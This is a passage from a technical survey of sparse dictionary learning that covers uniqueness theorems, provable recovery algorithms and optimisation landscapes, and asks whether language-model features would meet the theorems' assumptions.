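With 1,000 atoms and k = 10 there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible supports, and no data set contains them all. Some variety is essential, though. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are always active together. Since

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = ½(z₁ + z₂)(a₁ + a₂) + ½(z₁ − z₂)(a₁ − a₂),

a dictionary with a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ in place of the two atoms fits every data point, and no code becomes less sparse. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a better spark or coherence. If z₁ and z₂ are always equal, the last term vanishes, so the wrong dictionary gives sparser codes than the true one. Independence might still separate the pair, if the two coefficients vary independently when active and are not Gaussian, but that is the assumption of ICA and not of sparsity.

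The same trouble arises when only one of the atoms depends on the other. Let a₁ stand for "elephant" and a₂ for "animal", so that a₁ never appears without a₂ while a₂ often appears without a₁. For any number c,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = z₁(a₁ + ca₂) + (z₂ − cz₁)a₂.

The data may determine the animal direction, but the elephant direction can include any amount of it and still fit the data. Features of real data often form hierarchies like this one, so the problem matters in practice.

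Garfinkle and Hillar exclude such cases by requiring that, for each atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common. The elephant example shows that this requirement is necessary if sparsity is the only assumption about the codes. They also require every atom to belong to the same number of supports, which may be stricter than necessary. Under these conditions, the data need not include most of the possible supports. If the m atoms are arranged in a circle, the m runs of k consecutive atoms are enough. With 100 atoms in a ten-by-ten grid and k = 10, the ten rows and ten columns are enough, because each row shares exactly one atom with each column.

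A dictionary can be the only one that fits the data without fully satisfying the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with five perpendicular atoms and a sixth, a₆ = a₁ + a₃ + a₅. The six atoms are arranged in a circle, and each data point combines only two neighbours. Enough such data determine the dictionary, but a data point that combines a₅ and a₆ can still have a second 2-sparse code in that dictionary, because a₆ − a₅ = a₁ + a₃.

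Their theorem also allows for noise. Suppose a rival dictionary with k-sparse codes reproduces every noiseless data point to within ε. If ε is small enough, then after reordering and rescaling, each of the rival's atoms is within Cε of the corresponding true atom. The constant C becomes large when the subspaces are nearly aligned or when the points on one of them are nearly dependent. C has a formula, but evaluating it is infeasible for large problems.

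The catch is the number of points on each support, which must exceed (k − 1)·C(m, k). For 1,000 atoms and k = 10, the theorems require these amounts of data:

| Theorem | Supports that must occur | Points on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | all 2.6 × 10²³ | 11 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Hillar and Sommer, fixed codes for every dictionary | all 2.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁴⁷ |
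| Hillar and Sommer, random coefficients | all 2.6 × 10²³ | 11 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, circle of atoms | 1,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

No available dataset comes close to any of these sizes. They are sufficient, but probably far larger than necessary. The number in the last row is huge in order to rule out a rival dictionary that spreads the points of one true subspace almost evenly over all its own supports. In simulations with small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of that number was nearly always enough for this step. They leave the number actually needed as an open problem.

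### Square dictionaries

The counts fall sharply when there are as many atoms as dimensions and A is invertible. If A is known, the code of every data point can then be computed directly, so k can be as large as m − 1. Cohen and Gillis consider only m subspaces, each spanned by all the atoms but one, instead of one subspace per support. Each atom lies on the line where the m − 1 subspaces that contain it meet.

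Suppose P data points lie on one of these subspaces, F, and any m − 1 of the points are linearly independent. If F is not one of the rival's m large subspaces, each of those contains at most m − 2 of the points, because m − 1 of them would span F. But each point has at least m − k zeros in its rival code, so it lies on at least m − k of the rival's large subspaces. Hence P(m − k) ≤ m(m − 2). If P exceeds m(m − 2)/(m − k), F must therefore be one of the rival's large subspaces.

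For three atoms and k = 2, this means that four points on each plane are enough, but three may not be. Suppose two different dictionaries have three planes each. Each plane of one crosses each plane of the other in a line, which gives nine lines. With one data point on each line, every plane of either dictionary holds three points, and both dictionaries fit all nine. This example refuted a published theorem by Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki, although points placed at random on the planes would avoid this coincidence with probability one.

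A different arrangement of nine points does guarantee uniqueness. Four lie on one plane, three on a second and two on a third, with no point also on an earlier plane. Three other planes could cover at most three of the first four points, so every solution includes the first plane. Two other planes could then cover at most two of the next three points, so every solution also includes the second plane. The last two points determine the third plane.

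With 1,000 atoms and half of each data point's coefficients equal to zero, the theorem requires 1,997 points on each large subspace. Each point lies on 500 of the 1,000 subspaces, so at least 3,994 points are needed in total. If the proportion of zeros stays fixed, this minimum grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

When codes are very sparse, however, the linear independence condition can be impossible to meet. For 1,000 atoms and k = 10, the theorem needs 1,009 points on each subspace spanned by 999 atoms, and any 999 of those points must be linearly independent. The points that do not use a given one of these atoms lie in a 998-dimensional subspace, so there can be at most 998 of them. Each of the 999 atoms must therefore appear in at least 11 points, for a total of at least 10,989 appearances. But 1,009 points with ten atoms each provide only 10,090. The theorem is a strong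 result about fairly dense codes in square dictionaries, but superposition involves sparse codes and dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions.

### A score instead of a list of supports

Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, return to overcomplete dictionaries and select one by a score. Let r_j be the sum of the absolute values of atom j's coefficients over the whole data set. Among all dictionaries and codes that reproduce the data exactly, they look for the pair that minimises

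½ log det(AAᵀ) + √n · √(r₁² + … + r_m²).

The first term, the logarithm of the dictionary's volume, falls when the atoms shrink, and the second falls when the coefficients shrink. Shorter atoms need larger coefficients, so a low score requires a balance between the two terms.

Their theorem requires the codes to be "strongly scattered", rather than listing supports that must occur. To check this, one rescales each atom's coefficients so that their absolute values sum to one, and then forms every sum of the codes with weights between −1 and 1. These sums fill a region inside the cube [−1, 1]^m, and the region must contain a certain set that depends only on n and m. The condition also restricts where the boundaries of the region and this set touch. It therefore depends on the signs and sizes of the coefficients, as well as on which of them are zero.

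If the assumptions hold, every minimiser has the true dictionary. Recovering the codes also requires that minimising the sum of absolute coefficients finds them once the dictionary is known. Unlike the support theorems, which exclude every k-sparse alternative, this result allows k-sparse alternatives as long as they have a higher objective value. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the minimum.

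Sun and Huang state that random codes with fewer than n nonzero entries are very likely to be strongly scattered once the number of data points is of order (m²/n) log(m²/n). That would greatly improve on the numbers in the table, but it seems to conflict with their definition of strongly scattered. The set required by the definition covers every possible dictionary, including those with two parallel atoms, so it contains both (1, 1, 0, …, 0) and (1, −1, 0, …, 0) whenever m > n. A weighted sum of codes reaches 1 in its first entry only if each weight equals the sign of z₁ wherever z₁ is nonzero. Reaching (1, 1, 0, …, 0) therefore requires z₁ and z₂ to have the same sign whenever both are active, and reaching (1, −1, 0, …, 0) requires opposite signs. Both conditions can hold only if the two atoms are never active together. The same is true of every pair, so taken literally the definition allows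 only 1-sparse codes. The main inequality in the uniqueness proof uses only the part of the set that corresponds to the true dictionary, so a weaker condition may be enough for that theorem, but the sample-size estimate would then need a new proof.

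## Can the true dictionary be found in polynomial time?

The uniqueness theorems of the previous section require as many as 10⁴⁷ data points, because they must rule out rival dictionaries that fit the data only through an elaborate coincidence. Random codes make such coincidences very unlikely, so the data needed falls to an amount a computer can store. All the algorithms below rely on some randomness in the codes.

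The dictionary and the codes are also both unknown at the start. If the codes were known, least squares would give the dictionary, and if the dictionary were known, one could look for the codes. Popular methods such as K-SVD guess one, solve for the other and alternate, which often works but can fail if the first guess is poor. The algorithms in this section don't need a first guess.

### Sparse rows in a square dictionary

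If the data points are the columns of a matrix X and their codes are the columns of Z, then X = AZ, and row j of Z lists the coefficients of atom j over all N data points. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) assumes that A is square and invertible and that there is no noise. Every row of Z is then a weighted sum of the rows of X, so one can search for the rows of Z among such sums without knowing A.

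The rows of Z stand out because they are sparse. Suppose each coefficient is independently nonzero with probability 1%. Then about 1% of the entries in a row of Z are nonzero, compared with about 1.99% in a sum of two rows, since their nonzero entries rarely overlap. Spielman and colleagues prove that with on the order of n log n data points, the rows of Z are very probably the sparsest weighted sums available, which makes the factorisation unique. For n = 4,096, this is about 34,000 data points, ignoring constants.

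Minimising the number of nonzero entries in wᵀX over weights w is a hard combinatorial problem. Spielman and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is a linear program and so takes polynomial time. They exclude w = 0 by requiring r·w = 1, where r is one of the data points.

To see why this works, let b be the code of r and let v = Aᵀw. The weighted sum is then vᵀZ, and the constraint becomes b·v = 1. With random codes, the objective is roughly proportional to the sum of the absolute entries of v, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the largest entry of b. If b = (3, 1, 0), for example, the objective is about a third as large for v = (1/3, 0, 0) as for v = (0, 1, 0). The program therefore returns the row of Z for the atom with the largest coefficient in r. Other data points give other rows, and a greedy step keeps n linearly independent ones with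 the fewest nonzero entries.

If all nonzero coefficients are ±1, no atom has the largest coefficient. Setting r to the sum of two data points solves this. If the two points share exactly one atom, with the same sign in both, that atom has coefficient ±2 in the sum and the other active atoms have ±1. With this change, the proof covers codes with up to a constant times √n active atoms, given on the order of n² log² n data points, which is about 1.2 billion for n = 4,096. Spielman and colleagues conjectured that n log n would be enough.

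The limit on k comes from an incorrect solution that spreads its weight evenly over all the atoms in r. Its positive and negative terms partly cancel, which keeps its objective value low when many atoms are active. For n = 4,096 and coefficients of ±1, a rough calculation suggests that its objective value falls below that of the correct row at about k = 68, and other incorrect solutions may do so at smaller k. Spielman and colleagues prove that the version with a single data point fails with high probability once k exceeds a constant times √(n log n), and they report a nearly identical result for sums of two data points.

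The simulations were small, with n between 10 and 60 and k up to 10. A variant of the method solved almost every case except n = 10 with k of 6 or more, while K-SVD sometimes got stuck at a wrong answer even on fairly sparse problems. Some of the solved cases had k slightly above √n, so √n isn't a sharp limit at these sizes.

### Communities of data points

When atoms outnumber dimensions, the rows of Z are no longer weighted sums of the rows of X. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) compares pairs of data points instead. The inner product of two data points with codes z and z′ is the sum of z_p z′_q (a_p·a_q) over all pairs of active atoms, one from each point. With coefficients of ±1, a shared atom contributes ±1. The other pairs, about k² in number, contribute small cosines with random signs. In a random dictionary these cosines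 are around 1/√n, so their total is around k/√n, or 0.16 for n = 4,096 and k = 10. An inner product with absolute value above ½ is then good evidence of a shared atom.

The next step is to build a graph with one node per data point and an edge between every two points whose inner product passes this threshold. All the points that contain atom j form a densely connected community. However, each point belongs to k communities at once, and we cannot tell from an edge which atom is responsible for it.

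The algorithm avoids this problem by testing three data points at a time. If all three contain the same atom, a fourth point containing it will usually connect to all of them, and a fraction k/m of the data contains it. If no atom is in all three, a fourth point typically needs a different atom for each connection, which by a rough count happens with probability k⁶/m³. The algorithm can tell the two cases apart by counting common neighbours when k⁶/m³ is less than k/m, or equivalently when k < m^(2/5), which is the power of m in the theorem. Testing larger groups raises the limit on k towards √m but requires more data.

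Once the communities are known, the atoms are easy to estimate. Every point in community j contains a_j, so the data there vary most along a_j, and the leading singular vector approximates it. An alternating step then shrinks the error quickly. With n = 4,096, m = 8,192 and k = 10, the sample bound is about 14 million data points, ignoring constant factors, which is realistic. The method also tolerates independent Gaussian noise with more data.

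Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013) independently found a similar algorithm in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*. Their algorithm takes two connected data points, collects all their common neighbours, and accepts the collection if nearly all pairs drawn from it are connected. Its sample bound grows only like m log m, compared with roughly m² for the algorithm above when k is small. But it requires k to be at most about n^(1/4), which is 8 for n = 4,096, and the supports to be uniformly random.

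### The square-root barrier

These methods all stop working near k = √n, which is 64 for n = 4,096. At that point, the irrelevant terms in the inner products used to build the correlation graph add up to about one, as much as a shared atom contributes. Two random supports also share k²/m atoms on average, or about 50 when k = 640 and m = 8,192, so learning that two data points have an atom in common gives no information.

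In *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014) call this a fundamental limitation of the technique. The problem itself does not impose this limit. When the dictionary is known and has the restricted isometry property, efficient methods recover codes whose number of active atoms is nearly proportional to n.

They get past the barrier by looking for correlations between coordinates of the data, which they call pixels, instead of between data points. When an atom is active, the pixels where it has large entries rise together. The effect on one pixel is too small to notice, but the sum over a well-chosen small set of pixels shows whether the atom is active. The algorithm tries every small set, estimates an atom from each promising one, and uses the estimate to choose a larger and more reliable set.

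This requires each atom to have a strong effect on enough pixels, without overlapping too much with the other atoms. Trying every set takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. With its constants set to one, the bound is about 10²⁵⁰ steps for n = 4,096.

### High moments and sums of squares

In *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014) use moments, which also separate independent sources in ICA. For a direction u, they consider the average of (x·u)^d over the data, where d is a large even number. If u is an atom and the codes are sparse, x·u is usually small but occasionally large, so this average is large.

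After scaling, this average equals the sum of (a_j·u)^d over the atoms, plus an error that grows with the fraction of atoms active at once. For most directions the error is much larger than the sum, so the average can have many false peaks, and a local search could end at any of them.

The sum-of-squares method replaces the search over u with a search for a list of candidate moments of a probability distribution over directions. Under these candidate moments, the square of every polynomial up to some degree must have a nonnegative average. This problem is convex, so it has no false peaks. The list may not match the moments of any actual distribution, but Barak and colleagues prove that it is close enough to recover the atoms.

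When m is at most a constant multiple of n, the result allows k = m^(1−δ) for any fixed δ > 0 in polynomial time, and k equal to a small constant fraction of m in quasi-polynomial time. It puts no condition on coherence. But the error stays at a chosen constant, and choosing a smaller constant raises the exponent in the running time.

Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, reduced the running time for the constant-fraction case to polynomial, though the error is still constant. They use the convex problem to fill in plausible higher moments, then apply a classical decomposition by matrix diagonalisation. None of these algorithms is close to practical for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, which has about 1.2 × 10¹³ distinct fourth moments alone. Barak and colleagues describe their own algorithm as efficient only asymptotically.

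### Subspaces from a weighted covariance

Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, found a way to use correlations between data points even beyond the barrier. They pick a data point y and compute the covariance of the whole data set, weighting each point x by (x·y)². Points that share more atoms with y get slightly more weight on average. This difference is too small to detect from a single pair, but over a large data set it slightly increases the covariance in the directions of y's atoms. Removing the ordinary covariance leaves mostly this increase, and the k leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix approximately span the atoms of y.

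That gives one subspace per data point, and the atoms lie where the subspaces meet, as in the uniqueness proofs of the previous section. For m = 8,192 and k = 64, two random subspaces share half an atom on average, so intersecting pairs is enough. For k = 1,024, the formula gives groups of five. Two further steps recover the supports and then the signs of the coefficients. Simple averaging then makes the error arbitrarily small, given enough data, a clear advantage over the sum-of-squares results.

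In the hardest case, the method needs about n⁴ data points and n¹⁰ steps, which for n = 4,096 are 2.8 × 10¹⁴ and 10³⁶. The "almost linear" sparsity is a k of about n/log⁶ n, and log⁶ n is 331,000 when n = 4,096. With constants set to one, this bound allows 0.01 active atoms at that size and exceeds √n only at a dimension of around 10²⁰. The powers of the logarithm may well come from the proof rather than the algorithm, but for layers of realistic size the theorem gives no guarantee beyond the √n barrier.

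### Supports that are mostly arbitrary

The results so far assume that the supports are random or close to it. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) lets an adversary choose most of them. Only a small fraction of the data, which can be as small as one over a polynomial in n, needs random supports, and these data points don't have to be identified in advance. The signs of the coefficients must still be independent and random in all the data.

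The algorithm's main tool is a test for whether a candidate direction v is an atom. If it is, and the nonzero coefficients are ±1, then |v·x| is close to 1 for data points that contain the atom and close to 0 for the others. A mixture such as (a₁ + a₂)/√2 fails the test because it gives values near 0.71 whenever just one of the two atoms is active. The algorithm gets candidates by averaging the data, weighting each point by its inner products with a few chosen data points. When the chosen points share an atom, the average can point mostly in that atom's direction. The algorithm finds the frequent atoms first, then reselects the data so that rarer ones become frequent.

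The method works for k up to about √n divided by powers of log n. When all the supports are random, this limit rises to about n^(2/3), which is 256 for n = 4,096, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The same test gives a uniqueness result that needs far less data than those of the previous section. With coefficients of ±1, a polynomial number of data points determines the dictionary if every three atoms appear together in a reasonable share of the data. The supports can otherwise be arbitrary. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also show that it is not enough for every two atoms to appear together. Suppose there are four perpendicular atoms and each data point uses exactly two, with coefficients of ±1. Let

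b₁ = ½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄), b₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄), b₃ = ½(a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄), b₄ = ½(a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄).

Then a₁ + a₂ = b₁ + b₂ and a₁ − a₂ = b₃ + b₄, and the other pairs work the same way. Every data point is therefore a combination of two b's with coefficients of ±1, just as it is of two a's. If the coefficients varied in size, we could tell that the b's are the false dictionary.

### The algorithms compared

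The numbers in the third column assume n = 4,096, m = n where m matters, natural logarithms, and all constants equal to one. They are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

| Algorithm | Dictionary | Active atoms allowed | Condition on atoms | Condition on codes | Noise | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs of Spielman and colleagues | square | √n: 64 | invertible | independent entries, symmetric values | none | polynomial |
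| Correlation graph of Arora and colleagues | overcomplete | √n/log n: 8 | low coherence | nearly independent supports, random signs | Gaussian | polynomial |
| Clustering of Agarwal and colleagues | overcomplete | n^(1/4): 8 | low coherence, bounded spectral norm | uniform supports, values with mean zero | none | polynomial |
| Pixel sets of Arora and colleagues | overcomplete | m/log^2.5 n: 20 | strong effect on enough pixels, little overlap | nearly independent on-off entries | none | quasi-polynomial |
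| Sums of squares, Barak and colleagues | overcomplete by a constant factor | small fraction of m: 41 at 1% | bounded spectral norm | weakly dependent pairs, odd moments zero | small | quasi-polynomial, later polynomial |
| Weighted covariance of Novikov and White | m of order n log² n or more | n/log⁶ n: 0.01 | restricted isometry, evenly spread | uniform supports, symmetric values | none | polynomial |
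| Candidate test of Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan | overcomplete | √n over powers of log n: below 64 | low coherence | a small random share of supports, random signs | very small | polynomial |

The algorithms with the best asymptotic sparsity do not have the best figures here, because at this size logarithmic factors matter as much as powers of n. This column is therefore not a good basis for choosing a method.

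### Hardness and the least amount of data

Sparse coding is NP-hard in general, even with a known dictionary. We can't directly infer from this how hard it is to learn an unknown dictionary. The result is also consistent with the theorems above, which restrict the atoms and assume that the data come from random codes. For many natural dictionaries, including those with low coherence, sparse coding is easy when the code is sparse enough.

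No algorithm can learn an atom that never appears in the data, so there must be enough data points for every atom to appear at least once. If each of m atoms is active with probability k/m, this requires about (m/k) log m data points. For m = 4,096, that is about 34,000 when k = 1 and 530 when k = 64.

Counting unknowns gives another rough limit when the coefficients can take any value. N data points supply Nn numbers, and there must be at least as many of these as there are unknowns, which are the Nk coefficients and the m(n − 1) numbers describing the atoms. For m = n = 4,096 and k = 64, N must be at least 4,160. The uniqueness theorem for square dictionaries needs 34,000 data points, ignoring constants, which is fairly close to these limits. The figure of about a billion data points for the linear programs is what the proof for one particular algorithm requires, and later papers have reduced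 it.

### Would a network's features meet the conditions?

Fourteen million activation vectors are easy to collect from a language model, since every token of text produces one at each layer. The assumptions about the codes are a much bigger problem, above all the assumption that supports are nearly uniform and nearly independent.

Uniform supports would make all features about equally common and have them co-occur only by chance. Real features vary in frequency (a feature for English text is more common than one for an obscure chemical) and form hierarchies. In the correlation graph, for example, every data point in the "elephant" community also contains the "animal" atom. If the two atoms are perpendicular and have equal positive coefficients, the leading direction of that community is close to their sum, which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the elephant atom. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan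 describe the same failure for larger groups of atoms that usually occur together.

The correlation graph theorem has a version that allows more dependence between supports, but it lowers the permitted k to about n^(1/4) or less. The sum-of-squares condition allows two atoms to coincide more often. For on-off features where one always implies the other, its measure of dependence is the square root of the ratio of their frequencies. If 1% of the texts about animals are about elephants, the measure is 0.1, which might be acceptable. For two features that nearly always occur together, the measure is close to 1, and the theorem does not apply.

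The model with an adversary allows hierarchies in most of the data, so it looks like a better match, but it still requires some data points whose features were drawn at random, and ordinary text contains none. Its uniqueness result instead requires the condition on triples, which fails for mutually exclusive features, such as "the current word is *cat*" and "the current word is *dog*".

Random signs are doubtful as well. A feature that records whether a text is in French is naturally either zero or positive. Barak and colleagues mention a standard repair, subtracting one data point from another, which makes each coefficient symmetric around zero. This does not make the signs of different coefficients independent. If "elephant" and "animal" are both on in the first text and both off in the second, both differences are positive.

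It is hard to measure how far a network departs from these conditions, because counting how often features occur together requires knowing the features first. Counts based on a learned dictionary are only as accurate as that dictionary. If the algorithm merges two features that usually occur together, the counts can't show that they do.

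## Does ordinary local optimisation find the true dictionary?

Most people learn a dictionary by choosing a loss, starting from a guess and reducing the loss in small steps; few run the algorithms of the previous section. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, observed that these heuristics far outperformed the provable algorithms of the time in speed, data needed and quality of the answer. Nobody had yet explained why, and the explanations found since are partial.

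### The usual loss

The standard method looks for a dictionary A, with atoms of length one, and codes Z that minimise

½‖X − AZ‖² + λ‖Z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the ℓ1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, which favours sparse codes. Without the rule on length, doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so minimising the objective would make the atoms grow without limit.

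Minimising over A and Z together is a nonconvex problem because reordering the atoms or flipping their signs, with matching changes to their coefficients, gives another solution with the same loss. A dictionary of ten atoms has 10! × 2¹⁰ such versions, or about 3.7 billion. If the loss were convex, the midpoint of two of these solutions would have a loss no higher than theirs, but the midpoint of (A, Z) and (−A, −Z) is zero, which reconstructs none of the data.

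These copies are harmless, but the loss may also have false local minima, where a descent method stops at the wrong dictionary, and saddle points, where the slope is zero and progress can stall.

### What the penalty does to the coefficients

Suppose the atoms are known and perpendicular, and let c be the inner product of a data point with one of them. The best coefficient z minimises ½(c − z)² + λ|z|. The solution, called soft thresholding, moves c towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if |c| is at most λ. With λ = 0.5, a coefficient of 3 becomes 2.5, 0.8 becomes 0.3, and 0.4 becomes 0. The largest coefficient shrinks by 17% and the middle one by 63%, and more data does not reduce this bias.

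When atoms overlap, the shrinkage also depends on which other atoms are active. If two active atoms have a cosine of ½, each coefficient shrinks by 2λ/3 when they have the same sign and by 2λ when they have opposite signs (assuming neither reaches zero). A common way to correct this is to keep the support and recompute the coefficients by least squares. This removes the shrinkage but cannot recover a feature that the penalty has set to zero.

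### A local minimum at the truth

In *Dictionary Identification* (2009), Gribonval and Schnass asked when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the sum of absolute coefficients, subject to exact reconstruction. This problem is the limit of minimising the usual loss as λ goes to zero.

Two perpendicular atoms are enough to see what can happen. Suppose half the data points use one atom and half use both, with independent random signs, and rotate the dictionary by an angle t. A point with a single coefficient of 1 has cost 1 at the truth and cos t + sin t after the rotation, which is higher. A point with two coefficients of ±1 has cost 2 at the truth and 2 cos t after a rotation of up to 45 degrees, which is lower. For small angles, sin t grows in proportion to t while cos t falls only in proportion to t², so the first effect wins. The average costs are:

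| Rotation from the truth | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients ±1 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Gaussian coefficients | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.36 |

In the first row, the true dictionary is a local minimum, but so is a false dictionary at 45 degrees, which has a lower loss. In the second row, points that use both atoms have the same average loss at every angle, so only the single-atom points affect where the minima are, and the false minimum disappears. The true dictionary is a local minimum in both rows, so a theorem that proves only this doesn't show whether a false minimum also exists.

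Gribonval and Schnass's result covers square dictionaries and noiseless data with Gaussian coefficients. It needs on the order of n² log n / k data points, about 2.2 million for n = 4,096 and k = 64, ignoring constants. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) analysed the penalised loss used in practice, with overcomplete dictionaries, noise and outliers. They prove that if the atoms overlap little and λ is small enough, the loss has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, at a distance proportional to λ. For perpendicular atoms and unlimited noiseless data, this distance can be made arbitrarily small, even though the coefficients still shrink. Noise requires a larger λ, which limits the accuracy. The data may also contain outliers unrelated to the dictionary, provided their total energy is small compared with the number of good points.

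The required sample size is finite but grows like nm³, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for n = 4,096 and m = 8,192. For a dictionary made of two perpendicular bases, the condition on the coefficients can hold only if n exceeds about 20,000k², which rules out even k = 1 at n = 4,096. Constants this large probably come from the proof more than from the problem. The larger gap is that neither theorem includes an algorithm or covers random starts. A descent method that starts far from the good minimum may never get near it.

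### A landscape with no false minima

*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) closed this gap for square dictionaries. Like the linear programs of the previous section, its method searches weighted sums of the rows of X for one row of Z at a time. After whitening the data, it varies a unit vector q to minimise the average of h(q·x) over the data points x, where h(t) = ε log cosh(t/ε) is a smooth version of the absolute value.

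If the codes are very sparse and the atoms are the coordinate axes, this average is roughly proportional to |q₁| + … + |q_n|. In three dimensions, that sum equals 1 at (1, 0, 0), 1.41 at (1, 1, 0)/√2 and 1.73 at (1, 1, 1)/√3. The first point is a minimum and the last is a maximum. The middle one is a saddle, because tilting q towards either of its two axes lowers the value and tilting it towards the third raises it. In total, there are 6 minima (the three atoms and their negatives), 12 saddles and 8 maxima.

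Sun and colleagues prove that, in any dimension and with a polynomial number of data points, every local minimum is close to a true solution and every saddle has a direction in which the objective curves downwards. An algorithm that uses this curvature therefore succeeds from any starting point. The theorem holds with up to almost a third of the coefficients nonzero, about 1,365 at n = 4,096, whereas the linear programs work only up to about 64. It assumes noiseless data and independent Gaussian coefficients.

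Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright (2018), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent*, prove that when the atoms are perpendicular, plain gradient descent from a random start gets close to a solution in a number of steps that is a low-order polynomial in the dimension. This holds even though gradient descent doesn't measure curvature and the number of saddle points grows exponentially with the dimension.

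Sun and colleagues also tested real photographs. They cut each photograph into 4,096 patches of 8 by 8 pixels and fitted a perpendicular dictionary to it from 100 random starts, alternating between soft thresholding and a dictionary update. For each photograph, the final sums of absolute coefficients differed by less than 0.1% across the starts. These nearly equal sums suggest that false minima are not a serious problem for these photographs, though they do not prove that the runs found the same dictionary or the true one.

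Dependence between the coefficients may matter less than the theorem suggests. In three-dimensional plots with correlated coefficients, the same landscape appeared when the codes were sparse and disappeared when they were dense. With independent uniform coefficients, the true solutions turned from minima into maxima as the codes became denser. Similarly, if every point in the two-atom example uses both atoms with coefficients of ±1, the cost is 2 cos t, which is highest at the true solution. Sun and colleagues conclude that their method relies on sparsity rather than independence. But each coefficient in the plots was still switched on independently of the others, so the plots don't cover a feature like "elephant" that never appears without "animal".

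### Alternating steps from a good start

The sphere method, like the linear programs, works only for square dictionaries. Arora and colleagues allow overcomplete dictionaries, with m at most a constant multiple of n, but they need a good first guess Â. Each round of their simplest algorithm has two steps:

- **Decode:** for each data point x, compute Âᵀx and set every entry below C/2 in absolute value to zero. The result is the estimated code ẑ.
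- **Update:** add to each atom â_j the average of sign(ẑ_j)(x − Âẑ) over the data, multiplied by a step size η.

Here C is a lower bound on the size of the true nonzero coefficients. The step size is of order m/k, because each atom is active in only about a fraction k/m of the data.

If the estimated dictionary Â is close enough to the true one, decoding almost always finds the right support and signs. When atom j is active, the error x − Âẑ contains the part of a_j that â_j misses. The contributions of the other atoms have random signs and mostly average out, so the update moves â_j towards a_j. If the codes were fixed at their true values, the reconstruction error would be a convex function of the dictionary. The algorithm doesn't have the true codes, but its steps still go roughly downhill on that function.

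After s rounds, the expected squared distance between an estimated atom and the true one is at most

(1 − τ)^s × (initial squared distance) + O(k/n),

for some τ between 0 and ½. The error therefore shrinks geometrically until it reaches about √(k/n). Hard thresholding leaves the surviving coefficients at full size, so this remaining error does not come from ℓ1 shrinkage. It comes from overlap with the other active atoms, and a modified decoding step makes it negligible.

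For atoms with low coherence, the theorem allows k up to about √n/log n, which is about 8 when n = 4,096. With m = 8,192 atoms, each round then needs about 65,000 fresh data points, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is a realistic amount, and the error settles near 0.04. The harder requirement is that every atom must start within a small constant times 1/log n of the truth. If that constant is one, the distance is 0.12, or about 7 degrees. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all 8,192 atoms, with a largest cosine of about 0.06. Arora and colleagues use a separate spectral method to find the starting point, which makes the whole procedure provable but doesn't explain why random starts succeed.

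### Overcomplete dictionaries from random starts

Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, extend the landscape approach by searching for atoms instead of rows of Z. They maximise the average of (q·x)⁴ over vectors q of length one. If each coefficient is nonzero with probability θ and Gaussian when active, this average is

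3θ(1 − θ) Σ_j (a_j·q)⁴ + 3θ² (Σ_j (a_j·q)²)².

They assume that the atoms form a tight frame, meaning that the sum of (a_j·q)² is m/n for every q, so the second term is constant. The first term is largest when one inner product is much larger in magnitude than the others, as in the kurtosis search for ICA, so the best q lies close to an atom.

Qu and colleagues prove that, for m up to nearly 3n, every local maximum is near an atom or its negative and the other critical points are escapable. This was the first global result of its kind for overcomplete dictionaries, and it permits random starts. However, it gives no convergence rate, and its sample size grows like n⁶. Its explicit constants also rule out almost all overcomplete cases. For m = 2n, the coherence must be below about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is possible only in more than 30 billion dimensions. At n = 4,096, the theorem does not cover even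 one extra atom. Qu and colleagues consider their bound loose, and their experiments support this. With the unlimited-data version of the objective, random starts found atoms until m reached roughly n².

For random atoms, *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions* (2017) shows that local optimisation can reach an atom in polynomial time if it starts at a point with a slightly higher objective than a typical random point. *Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration on Random Overcomplete Models* (2022) proves that tensor power iteration, a standard method, needs at least polynomially many steps in the dimension when it starts at a random point. This refuted a conjecture that the number of steps grows only logarithmically, but the paper leaves open whether polynomially many steps are enough.

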